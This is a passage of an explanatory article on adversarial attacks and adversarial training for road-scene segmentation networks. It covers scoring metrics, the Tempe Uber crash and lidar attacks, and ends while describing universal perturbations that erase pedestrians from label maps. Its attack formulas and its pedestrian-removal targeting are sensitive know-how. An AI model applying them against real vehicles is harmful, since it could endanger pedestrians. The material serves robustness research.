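# Adversarial training of segmentation networks for driving scenes, and whether it protects pedestrians and cyclists from attack

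## Segmentation of road scenes, adversarial attacks and adversarial training

Semantic segmentation assigns one class, such as road, car, person or vegetation, to every pixel of an image. An automated car can use it to locate the edges of the road and other road users in a camera picture. Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures, but like other image-recognising networks they are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are patterns of tiny colour changes that an attacker computes to make the output badly wrong. A human viewer does not notice the changes, but in a street scene they can make the network label a pedestrian as pavement or hedge.

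Adversarial training is the main method of hardening a network against adversarial attacks. Developers attack their own network during training and train it on the attacked images. The method has a long record in image classification, where a network gives one label to a whole image, but a shorter and more disputed one in segmentation. Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020), in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, made the first thorough attempt and reported solid gains. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, attacked the best-known hardened networks again with more effort and found most of them far more vulnerable than earlier reports had suggested. Pedestrians and cyclists pose a further difficulty because they often cover very few pixels, and both the usual training objective and the usual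 scores count pixels.

### How a network labels an image

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue). A segmentation network takes the grid and returns, for every pixel, one number per class. These raw scores are the logits, and the predicted class is simply the one with the highest logit. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits $u_1, \dots, u_K$ of a pixel into probabilities that add up to one:

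$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{u_j}}$$

Suppose a network with only three classes gives a pixel on a pedestrian's coat logits of 3 for person, 2 for vegetation and 0 for road. The probabilities are roughly 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%, so the network labels the pixel "person". If a change in the image lowers the person logit by 0.6 and raises the vegetation logit by 0.6, they become 2.4 and 2.6. This moderate shift is enough to change the label to "vegetation". For a 1024×512 image and 19 classes, the network computes nearly ten million logits and assigns 524,288 labels.

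The images in driving studies mostly come from Cityscapes, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) describe in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. A car with a stereo camera behind the windscreen drove through 50 cities, most of them German, in spring, summer and autumn. They deliberately left out heavy rain and snow. They chose 5,000 frames by hand from 27 of the cities, and annotators outlined the objects in them, which took more than an hour and a half per image. For the other 23 cities, annotators drew rough polygons on 20,000 more images, in less than seven minutes each. The 5,000 finely labelled images are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, and no city appears in more than one group. The test labels are not public, and an attack usually needs the correct labels, so attack studies generally use the 500 validation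 images.

Annotators labelled 30 classes, and the evaluation uses 19 of them. Two are for people (person and rider) and six for vehicles (bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train). The other eleven cover the surroundings: sky, vegetation, terrain, road, sidewalk, buildings, walls, fences, poles, traffic lights and traffic signs. "Person" means anyone who would get around by walking, including someone pushing a bicycle. "Rider" covers people on bicycles, motorcycles and skateboards, and people in wheelchairs. "Bicycle" covers only the machine, so a cyclist in traffic is labelled with two classes. Buggies, luggage and animals go into a void group that is not scored. The scenes are crowded, with about seven people per finely labelled image, compared with 0.8 in KITTI, an older driving dataset.

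### What the scores measure

Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that get the right class. In a 1024×512 image, half the width and height of a Cityscapes frame, a pedestrian some way down the road may fill a patch 20 pixels wide and 50 high. That is 1,000 of 524,288 pixels, or 0.19% of the image. If a network labels 95% of the pixels correctly, including the pedestrian, and an attack makes it label the whole pedestrian as vegetation, pixel accuracy falls from 95.00% to 94.81%, a drop too small to notice in a results table.

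Intersection over union, or IoU, looks at one class at a time:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

TP counts the pixels of the class that the network labelled correctly, FP the pixels to which it gave the class wrongly, and FN the pixels of the class that it missed. The mean over all classes is the mIoU, the usual headline figure. If the distant pedestrian were the only person in the dataset, losing her would take the IoU of "person" from 100% to zero. But the standard calculation pools the counts over all test images. Add one pedestrian close to the camera, 100 pixels wide and 300 high and correctly labelled, and the IoU after the loss of the distant one is 30,000 divided by 31,000, or 96.8%. One missed person out of two has cost three points. (Halmosi and colleagues therefore also compute mIoU for each image separately and then average, which gives small objects more weight.)

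Averaging over classes also makes a failure on pedestrians look smaller. FCN-8s, a baseline network that Cordts and colleagues trained, reached an mIoU of 65.3% and an IoU of 77.1% for "person". If it had missed every pedestrian in the test set, its mIoU would have dropped by 77.1/19, or about four points, to roughly 61% (slightly less, since the lost pixels would also count as errors in other classes). The same network trained on half-resolution images scored 61.9%, so mIoU alone barely distinguishes a network that misses all pedestrians from one trained on smaller images.

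Because IoU favours large objects, Cityscapes introduced a second measure, the instance-level iIoU, for classes whose objects annotators had outlined individually. It weights each pixel of an object by the average object size in that class divided by the size of the object, so that a small figure counts as much as a large one. On clean images, switching from IoU to iIoU lowers the score of FCN-8s from 77.1% to 55.9% for persons, from 51.4% to 33.4% for riders and from 66.8% to 49.6% for bicycles, but only from 92.6% to 83.9% for cars. Studies of adversarial robustness have nonetheless mostly reported pixel accuracy and pooled mIoU.

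### Computing an attack

An attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the network's error as large as possible while staying too small to see. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, write this as a maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{a} L\big(f(x+\delta)_a,\, y_a\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^{wh \times c}$$

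Here $x$ is the image of width $w$ and height $h$ with $c$ colour values per pixel, $f$ is the network, $a$ runs over the pixels, and $y_a$ is the correct class of pixel $a$. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This is 0.11 if the probability is 90% and 2.30 if it is 10%. The first condition is the noise budget, which limits the largest change to any single colour value, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, to at most $\varepsilon$. The second condition keeps the result a valid image.

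Most segmentation studies set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each value by up to eight levels. Xu and colleagues use 0.03×255, or 7.65 levels, arguing that people begin to notice larger changes. $\varepsilon$ limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change, so the attacker can alter all 1.57 million values in a 1024×512 image at once.

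The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the simplest way of using this freedom. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss. Then they apply backpropagation, the procedure that normally shows how the loss depends on the network's weights, to find out how it depends on the input instead. The result is a gradient: for every colour value, a number that gives the direction and the rate in which the loss changes if that value rises a little. FGSM discards the size of these numbers and keeps their signs:

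$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

with $\theta$ for the weights of the network. With a budget of eight levels, a red value of 120 becomes 128 where the gradient is positive and 112 where it is negative.

The survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) derives why the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. Close to the original image, the loss is approximately linear in the input, $L(x') \approx L(x) + \nabla L^{T}(x'-x)$, so each colour value contributes its gradient times its change, independently of the others. The attacker therefore does best by moving every value as far as the budget $\varepsilon$ allows in whichever direction raises the loss, for a total gain of $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Each term may be tiny, but there are over a million of them and all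 raise the loss. Goodfellow et al. took the success of such a crude method as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. One of their image classifiers mislabelled 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The straight line is only an approximation, though, and it gets worse with distance from the original image. FGSM takes the whole budget in a single leap on the strength of one gradient. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that its inventors designed it to be fast rather than optimal, and that an iterative version with smaller steps does better. The version that has become standard is projected gradient descent, PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it:

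$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

PGD starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and then applies the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$, which pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. It then computes the gradient at the new point and repeats. For CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two levels each and a budget of eight levels. With this budget, a colour value of 120 can move anywhere between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 119, 121, 123, 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts to 128, where it stays. If the gradient changes sign on the way, the value reverses direction, which FGSM cannot do.

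Extra attack steps make a large difference. On Cityscapes, Xu and colleagues attacked an undefended PSPNet-type segmentation network with a close relative of PGD that starts from the clean image. The network's mIoU was 74.6% on clean images, 26.2% after two attack steps, 5.5% after four and 2.1% after six. The effect is milder in hardened networks. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Even the last figure is only an upper bound on the network's robustness, because a stronger attack may exist. Mądry and colleagues argued that the bound should be close. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. Their evidence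 came from classifiers of small images, and the conjecture later held up less well for segmentation.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

The formulas so far describe an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims at a particular one. It uses the chosen wrong label in place of the correct one and goes down the gradient instead of up, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) shows by setting the two formulas side by side:

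$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

In segmentation the target $t$ is a full label map rather than the single label used in classification, and the attacker can choose it freely. For example, the target can replace the pedestrians with road and leave everything else unchanged. Croce and colleagues show a cruder example on ADE20K, a dataset of general indoor and outdoor scenes. They targeted "grass" or "sky" for the whole image, and a budget of only 2/255 was enough to change an undefended network's output completely. Untargeted attacks are convenient for evaluating a network because they yield a single measure of the damage, but an attacker who wants to cause a collision cares about a few specific pixels and would prefer the rest of the map to look normal.

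Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, because computing the gradient requires the network's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack these are hidden, and Yan and Yin divide such attacks by what the attacker can still use. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on their own network and hopes that it also works on the target. In the other two types, the attacker queries the target and sees either its confidence scores or only the final class.

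Transfer attacks are a much easier test than white-box attacks. The adversarially trained CIFAR10 network that kept 50.0% accuracy under seven white-box steps kept 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy of itself. It kept 86.0%, barely below its clean score, when they came from a copy trained without adversarial training. Someone who ran only that last test would have concluded that the problem was solved. Researchers who want to know how robust a network is therefore prefer the white-box setting, even where it gives the attacker unrealistic access. That access is plausible for cars, since an owner may be able to extract the software. Most of this literature also assumes, in both settings, that the attacker can alter the digital image between the camera and the network. An attacker who can only put up a poster by the roadside faces different constraints.

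### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues changed the objective so that the adversary moves first on every image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training of a network that does well even under the worst permitted perturbation. In practice developers solve it approximately, in a loop:

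1. Draw a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's present weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, still with the correct labels.
4. Update the weights to lower that loss, discard the attacked images, and go back to the start.

The second step has to use the current weights, because a perturbation that fooled the network earlier in training may no longer do so. The fourth relies on Danskin's theorem, which shows that, under certain conditions, the gradient at the worst perturbation also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not strictly meet those conditions, as Mądry and colleagues concede, and an attack of a few steps does not find the exact worst perturbation. They still found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

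Proving that the inner maximum is small for every image would guarantee that no permitted perturbation could do damage. But adversarial training only estimates that maximum from the loss that one particular attack finds, which can be much lower. When Mądry and colleagues trained with one-step FGSM and a large budget, the networks adapted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and showed no robustness against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned the same class to every image, although the same architecture learned to classify well under ordinary training. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean images, from 95.2% to 87.3% for the large network on CIFAR10.

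Adversarial training takes much more computation than normal training. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step, and the weight update needs one more. Croce and colleagues therefore estimated that training with $k$ attack steps takes $k+1$ times as much computation as normal training, or four times as much for three steps. They also found that segmentation networks needed more passes over the training data than usual. Segmentation is demanding even without attacks. When Cordts and colleagues trained their baselines on full two-megapixel frames in 2016, the job did not fit into the memory of the largest graphics processor available, and they had to cut each image in half. These demands largely explain why three-step training attacks are common in published work.

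Adversarial training is easily confused with "adversarial learning", which in many segmentation papers means a technique taken from generative adversarial networks, where two networks train against each other. In segmentation, the second network learns to distinguish predicted label maps from human-drawn ones, and the segmentation network learns to produce maps that the second network classifies as human-drawn. The aim is typically to get more realistic maps or to make use of unlabelled images. The procedure does not perturb the input, so the network does not train on attacked images. Xu and colleagues note that it is not equivalent to adversarial training and "cannot guarantee defense".

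### Half a million decisions at once

An attack on a classifier has succeeded as soon as one label changes. An untargeted attack on a segmentation network has to change as many labels as it can, at least 100,000 per image by the count of Croce and colleagues and 524,288 in the example above, and a single perturbation has to serve them all. The pixels do not always agree. The scores for each depend on a wide region around it, so a change that pushes one pixel over the boundary may pull its neighbour back. The gradient is a sum over all pixels, and with cross-entropy the pixels that are already wrong contribute most to it, so that much of the attack's effort goes into making wrong labels more wrong. (Newer attacks use loss functions made for segmentation to avoid this.)

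The harder optimisation problem can make a network seem more robust than it is. If PGD with a few steps leaves many pixels correctly classified, the network may be robust or the attack may have stopped too early, and the score would look the same in either case.

The attacker has the advantage, however, when the target is a single pedestrian. Removing the distant figure from the earlier example requires changing only 1,000 labels, and the attacker can alter the colour values of the whole image to do it. Protecting her also does little to reduce the training loss, because the standard loss averages the cross-entropy over all pixels and her 1,000 pixels carry 0.19% of the weight. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "person" from near certainty to 1% on every one of them, the average loss of the image rises by less than 0.01.

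## What happens when a car takes a person or a bicycle for vegetation

A wrong label from a segmentation network causes harm only through the driving software that uses the label map. How much harm it causes depends on what the wrong label is and on what else the car can sense.

### From the label map to the brakes

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of attacks on the AI components of automated cars, describes the usual design as a chain of modules. Perception, which includes segmentation, object detection and object tracking, turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Prediction estimates each object's future position, heading and speed. Planning then chooses a trajectory that is safe given those estimates, and the vehicle's controls carry it out.

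The class of an object matters most at the prediction stage. A pedestrian may step off the kerb and a cyclist will probably carry on along the lane, but a hedge stays where it is. *OASIS* (2023), which describes software for surveying pavements by camera, classes building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign and vegetation as static, and person, rider, bicycle and the motor vehicles as moving. If a network labels a pedestrian "car", the prediction software still expects her to move, though probably in the wrong way, whereas the label "vegetation" puts her in the static group.

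Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h and a woman is walking towards its lane from the side at 1.5 metres per second. She is three metres from the lane, and the car is 40 metres from the point where she will cross. If the software classifies her as a pedestrian, it can predict that she will be in the lane in two seconds, and braking hard, at 7 m/s², would stop the car in 13.8 metres. If it classifies her as a bush, it predicts that she will stay where she is. When she enters the lane, the car is 12.2 metres away and can no longer stop in time. If the system needs another half second to react, the car reaches her at about 39 km/h.

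"Road" would be a worse label once she is in the lane, because the planner might treat the space she occupies as free. A planner will normally avoid vegetation that stands in its way. But vegetation is a more believable error at the roadside, where the software still has time to predict a crossing. Greenery lines many streets, so a check for implausible label maps would probably let one more bush through. (An attacker who can choose the target label, as in the targeted attacks described above, can choose for the same reasons.)

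### Confusion with vegetation on ordinary images

Class scores such as IoU reflect how many pixels of a class a network missed or wrongly added, but not how it labeled the missed ones. Finding that out requires a confusion matrix, which tabulates true classes against predicted ones. Published matrices for driving scenes show that confusion with vegetation occurs even without an attack, though the clearest examples come from networks that label three-dimensional space rather than camera pixels.

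*A Spatiotemporal Approach to Tri-Perspective Representation for 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2024) used nuScenes, a large driving dataset, to test a network that labels the space around a car. The network was correct for 97% of what it labelled drivable surface, 90% of what it labelled vegetation and 83% of what it labelled cars. It often labelled bicycles as "manmade" or "vegetation", which the paper attributes to similar appearance or to the varied places in which bicycles turn up. Part of the explanation may also be that the wall or bush behind a bicycle is visible through its frame.

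Unfamiliar surroundings make the problem worse. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) trained a network on one dataset of scans from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and tested it on another. On the first dataset, terrain was the class it most often confused with vegetation, an understandable and seldom dangerous error. On the second, it confused almost all known classes with vegetation. The network seems to have defaulted to vegetation when uncertain. A car's network faces a similar change of surroundings when the car enters a new town.

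*MetaFusion* (2019) counted missed person segments rather than missed pixels in the 500 Cityscapes validation images. A segmentation network built on MobileNetV2, a small and fast architecture, missed 839 person segments and reported 865 that were not there. It used the standard rule of giving each pixel its most probable class, which works against rare classes. If a pixel has a probability of 60% for vegetation and 30% for person, this rule picks vegetation. The maximum-likelihood rule first divides each probability by how common the class is in the dataset. If vegetation fills 15% of all pixels and people 1%, the results are 4 for vegetation and 30 for person, so this rule picks person. With it, the same network missed only 476 person segments, but the false ones rose to 4,885 and mIoU fell by 8.4%.

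*MetaFusion* adds a second model that predicts which of the extra segments are real. It cut the 4,885 false segments to a third while keeping 78.79% of the additional correct ones, and mIoU fell by only 0.4%. The method is old and newer networks score better, but the trade-off applies to any network. Developers can detect more of the pedestrians a network misses by accepting more false detections, but these can make a car brake dangerously for people who aren't there.

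Recent methods still miss pedestrians who are far away. *CorrMem* (2026), which stores corrections of earlier segmentation errors and reuses them, found a smaller share of the pedestrians in Cityscapes than in Waymo's driving data because many Cityscapes pedestrians are very small and distant. When a distant person stands in front of a hedge, the logits for person and vegetation may already be close, so an attack would need only the small shift worked out in the previous section to make the network label the person as vegetation.

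### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained a log of how the system classified her and where it expected her to go. Few other records show in such detail how a wrong label affects braking. But the crash was not an attack, most of the labels came from lidar rather than camera images, and the system never classified her as "vegetation".

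According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted an object's path from the typical goal of its class and from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of driving along that lane. "Other" objects had no goal, so the software assumed they were static and treated them as possible obstacles only if they stood directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier tracking history and started again.

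| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
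| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on its path |

The system never predicted that the woman was walking across the road, because it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough to build up a little history, the software also used the goal assigned to that label, and it predicted that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along the lane. 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as static and planned to steer around her, though she was still moving into the car's path. Three tenths of a second later, that plan was no longer possible.

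By then it was also too late to brake within the system's limits. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2 seconds left. The software also suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, to guard against false alarms and let the human operator take over. If a collision was unavoidable after that second, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Radar had first detected her about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and a car at 44 mph could have stopped in about 41 metres even with the caps on braking.

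Under the Cityscapes labelling rules the woman would have been a "person", since she was pushing the bicycle, not riding it. Uber's software had no rule for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it would not have assigned her a goal even with the right label. But the NTSB notes that it could predict such a crossing from observed speed if it continuously detected someone and classified them as a pedestrian, so a steady, correct label might have allowed it to predict hers.

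The label errors were one of several factors in the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. An attentive operator would probably have had time to act. The board considered the system's inability to classify the pedestrian correctly a foreseeable limitation of a test vehicle, which Uber should have addressed with additional safeguards.

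Uber's repairs after the crash are relevant to the vegetation problem. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, no longer suppressed braking, and braked even where that could only soften the impact. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the time of the impact. This was Uber's own simulation, and the new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much any one repair contributed.

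A wrong label does less harm if the software keeps a record of the object's past positions. If it has tracked a "bush" moving four metres in three seconds, it can predict further movement despite the label. But the software must first have detected a separate object. In Tempe it had, because radar and lidar both detected something solid in the road. In a label map from a camera, a pedestrian whose pixels are all labelled "vegetation" can merge with the hedge behind her, which may leave the software no separate object to track.

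### What other sensors, detectors and tracking can catch

The main argument for carrying several kinds of sensor is that noise in a camera image does not alter the echo of a laser pulse or a radar wave. The car still has a measurement of a solid object even when the camera image is labelled as vegetation. The weak point is the next step, when the car has to decide what the object is and whether it matters. Uber's test car combined lidar, radar and eleven cameras and still got that decision wrong.

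Lidar segmentation networks, which assign a class to every measured point, can also be attacked. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Mahima, Perera and colleagues (2023) attacked six of them on SemanticKITTI, a dataset of labelled lidar scans. A scan is a list of points, each with three coordinates and an intensity, and the researchers tried three ways of changing it.

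The first moves existing points slightly, with FGSM, PGD and a variant of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next. Because there is no natural limit like the 8/255 of images, they added a penalty for distance to the attacker's objective:

$$L = L_{seg} - \lambda L_{dist}$$

$L_{seg}$ is the network's segmentation loss, $L_{dist}$ is the squared distance between the original and altered points, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying inconspicuous. The second attack copies the points to which the loss is most sensitive and shifts the copies, and the third deletes the most sensitive points. If an attacker deletes every point on a car, the remaining points may all have correct labels even though the car has vanished, so Mahima and colleagues also count the deleted points as errors.

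Cylinder3D, a network that divides space into cells, was the most vulnerable of the six. Points at ground level were especially easy to disturb with small shifts. Perturbations computed on one network worked less well on networks that process the raw points directly. The attacks were digital and used the networks' gradients, so an attacker would need access to the data inside the car. Mahima and colleagues also report earlier work with physical objects, including 3D-printed shapes that fooled the lidar segmentation networks in Baidu's Apollo driving software, and similar shapes that degraded systems combining camera and lidar. They still conclude that fooling lidar networks takes much larger manipulations than fooling image networks, because lidar networks can learn from objects' shapes while image networks rely mainly on texture. Lidar therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for an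 attacker to have a pedestrian classified as vegetation.

Many cars also run a separate object detector, which draws boxes around pedestrians instead of labelling pixels. It is a less independent check than lidar because it usually works on the same camera image, and noise computed against one network may affect the other. Even without an attack, the detector may miss the same pedestrians as the segmentation network. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) says the primary safety aim in training such detectors is to miss fewer pedestrians, and it expects more misses when other people or objects partly hide a pedestrian. Someone stepping out from behind a bush is hard for both kinds of network to recognise. The paper also finds that the standard test subsets leave out some pedestrians, and it includes them by using segmentation labels to sort the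 errors.

Tracking protects against brief errors. A tracker that has followed a pedestrian for two seconds can carry her position forward through a few frames in which the network labels her as vegetation. Shen and colleagues cite this as one reason a perception error need not cause a driving error, though they also list attacks on the tracker. An attacker who can alter every frame has a better chance of sustaining the error for longer than the tracker can compensate. A later section covers noise that works on most images without being recomputed for each one, which would make such an attack much easier.

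The car in Tempe had left the factory with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which can detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variants of the woman's path, assuming perfect sensors, and found that with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing body, recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard car of the same model avoided the dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it. A simple separate system may therefore prevent or soften a crash when the main system makes a mistake, if it has its own sensors and can apply the brakes.

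### From a fooled network to a moving car

Researchers have studied attacks on perception far more than the effects of those attacks on what the whole vehicle does. Shen and colleagues collected 53 papers from 2017 to 2021 that tried to connect attacks or defences with real driving. More than 86% of them targeted perception, and none studied prediction or planning, the two stages at which a wrong label led to a wrong expectation in the Tempe system. Shen and colleagues left out papers that add noise to digital images without explaining how an attacker could do so in a real car, a criterion that would exclude much of the work on segmentation discussed here.

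Shen and colleagues describe two gaps. The first is between what an attacker can do on the street, such as putting up a sticker, and the pixel changes that an attack algorithm calculates. The second is between the network's error and the vehicle's behaviour. A missed object may be too far away to affect emergency braking, or the tracker may keep track of it while the network briefly misses it.

To measure the second gap, they built a simulation platform and ran the field's best-known kind of attack, which hides stop signs from the camera, under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector alone were quite different from those for the whole car and often contradicted them. The test covered stop signs rather than pedestrians, and detection rather than segmentation, but it is still a reason not to infer the number of crashes from a fall in mIoU. Errors on road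 surface and buildings may halve a network's score while the car still drives safely, and missing one pedestrian may hardly change the score even though the car hits and kills her.

The gap may be narrowing as driving systems change. In 2022 Shen and colleagues wrote that industrial systems mostly used separate modules, which are easier to debug and to supplement with fixed safety rules. End-to-end networks, which go straight from sensor data to driving decisions, were used only for demonstrations, they wrote. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri describe an industry trend towards end-to-end designs in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of work published up to May 2025. They list segmentation networks such as DeepLabv3+, Mask R-CNN and SAM among current perception tools, alongside object detectors, and say that planning uses such outputs directly, with little human oversight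 or redundancy. They write that a perturbation can now spread through planning into low-level control, and that combining sensors may amplify it.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues' main example of a camera-centred design is Tesla, which deliberately omits lidar and radar from its driving systems. Mahima and colleagues, by contrast, describe a gradual move by developers from camera images to three-dimensional sensing. Both are happening, and pedestrians' protection differs between them because an attacker has to defeat or override a second kind of measurement in a car with lidar. A camera-only car relies entirely on networks that receive the same images, and if a single network also plans the drive, there may be no label map to check independently. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues base their case on how such systems are built and on earlier attacks, not on a test in which noise made a production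 car drive at a pedestrian.

### What the rules ask of manufacturers

In 2019 the NTSB criticised US federal policy for providing no way to evaluate automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 155, a cybersecurity regulation in force since 2021 and mandatory for new cars in the European Union, requires manufacturers to run a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and protect against them. Its annex of threats includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. Manufacturers could reasonably count noise in a camera image as the same kind of threat, but the regulation leaves the choice of tests to them and the approval authority.

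ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it are expected to argue, with evidence, that errors in these components do not create an unreasonable risk for the vehicle as a whole. The specification sets no minimum score on attacked images for pedestrians or any other class.

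## Erasing pedestrians from the segmentation map

An attacker who wants a car to overlook pedestrians could compute one noise pattern in advance and add it to every camera frame, which is much more convenient than computing new noise for each frame. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) found such a pattern for a segmentation network in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*. It removed most pedestrians from the label maps of street images that they had not used to compute it.

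Noise that works on most images is called a universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already computed universal perturbations for image classifiers, but the attacker could not choose which wrong label they caused. Segmentation looked harder because neighbouring pixels can pull the noise in different directions.

Metzen and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, which Cordts and colleagues had used as a baseline. They trained it without attacked images on Cityscapes frames reduced to 1024×512 pixels, and it reached an mIoU of 64.8% on the clean validation images.

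### One street scene for every image

Their first attack aims to make the network return the same label map for every image. They chose the hand-drawn label map of an arbitrary Cityscapes frame from Mönchengladbach as the target. They optimised the noise on all 2,975 training images, added it to the 500 validation images, and measured the share of pixels whose predicted label matched the target.

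With a noise budget of 2 levels out of 255, 60.9% of the pixels matched, rising to 80.3% at 5 levels, 91.0% at 10 and 96.3% at 20. The figures were almost the same on the training images (92.7% at 10 levels), so the noise did not depend on the images used to compute it. Metzen and colleagues used 10 levels as their standard budget and judged that people notice noise of this strength only on closer inspection.

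The lowest of these figures overstates the effect of the noise, because street scenes resemble one another. A pixel at the bottom centre of the image is usually road in both the real scene and the target, so it counts as a success even if the noise does nothing. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, ran several attacks with a fixed target scene that made only about half of the pixels wrong, which they attributed to this overlap. If half of the pixels also matched the target in the 2017 experiment before any noise was added, the noise at 2 levels changed few of the others, but at 10 levels it changed about four fifths of them.

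The noise looks faintly like the target scene. Where the target has buildings and fences, the noise consists mostly of horizontal and vertical edges, and when Metzen and colleagues fed the noise alone into the network, it produced a map very similar to the target. They suggest that the attack exploits networks' learned ability to recognise objects whether the contrast is strong or weak, which may allow the faint outline of a building to outweigh the real street in the picture.

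A frozen street map would be of little use against a moving car, since the road ahead would appear to stop changing. That attack was meant for fixed surveillance cameras, where an attacker could replay the label map of an empty shop during a burglary. A second attack, designed for driving, keeps the map of the real scene and removes only the people.

### The target map without pedestrians

This attack needs a different target for every image. Metzen and colleagues built each one from the network's own prediction on the clean image, because an attacker would not have the hand-drawn labels. Let $I_o$ be the set of pixels that the network labels "person" and $I_{bg}$ the set of all other pixels, which they call background even though it includes cars and riders. Background pixels keep their predicted label. A person pixel at row $i$ and column $j$ takes the label of the nearest background pixel:

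$$y^{\text{target}}_{ij} = y^{\text{pred}}_{i'j'}, \qquad (i',j') = \underset{(i',j') \in I_{bg}}{\arg\min}\; (i'-i)^2 + (j'-j)^2$$

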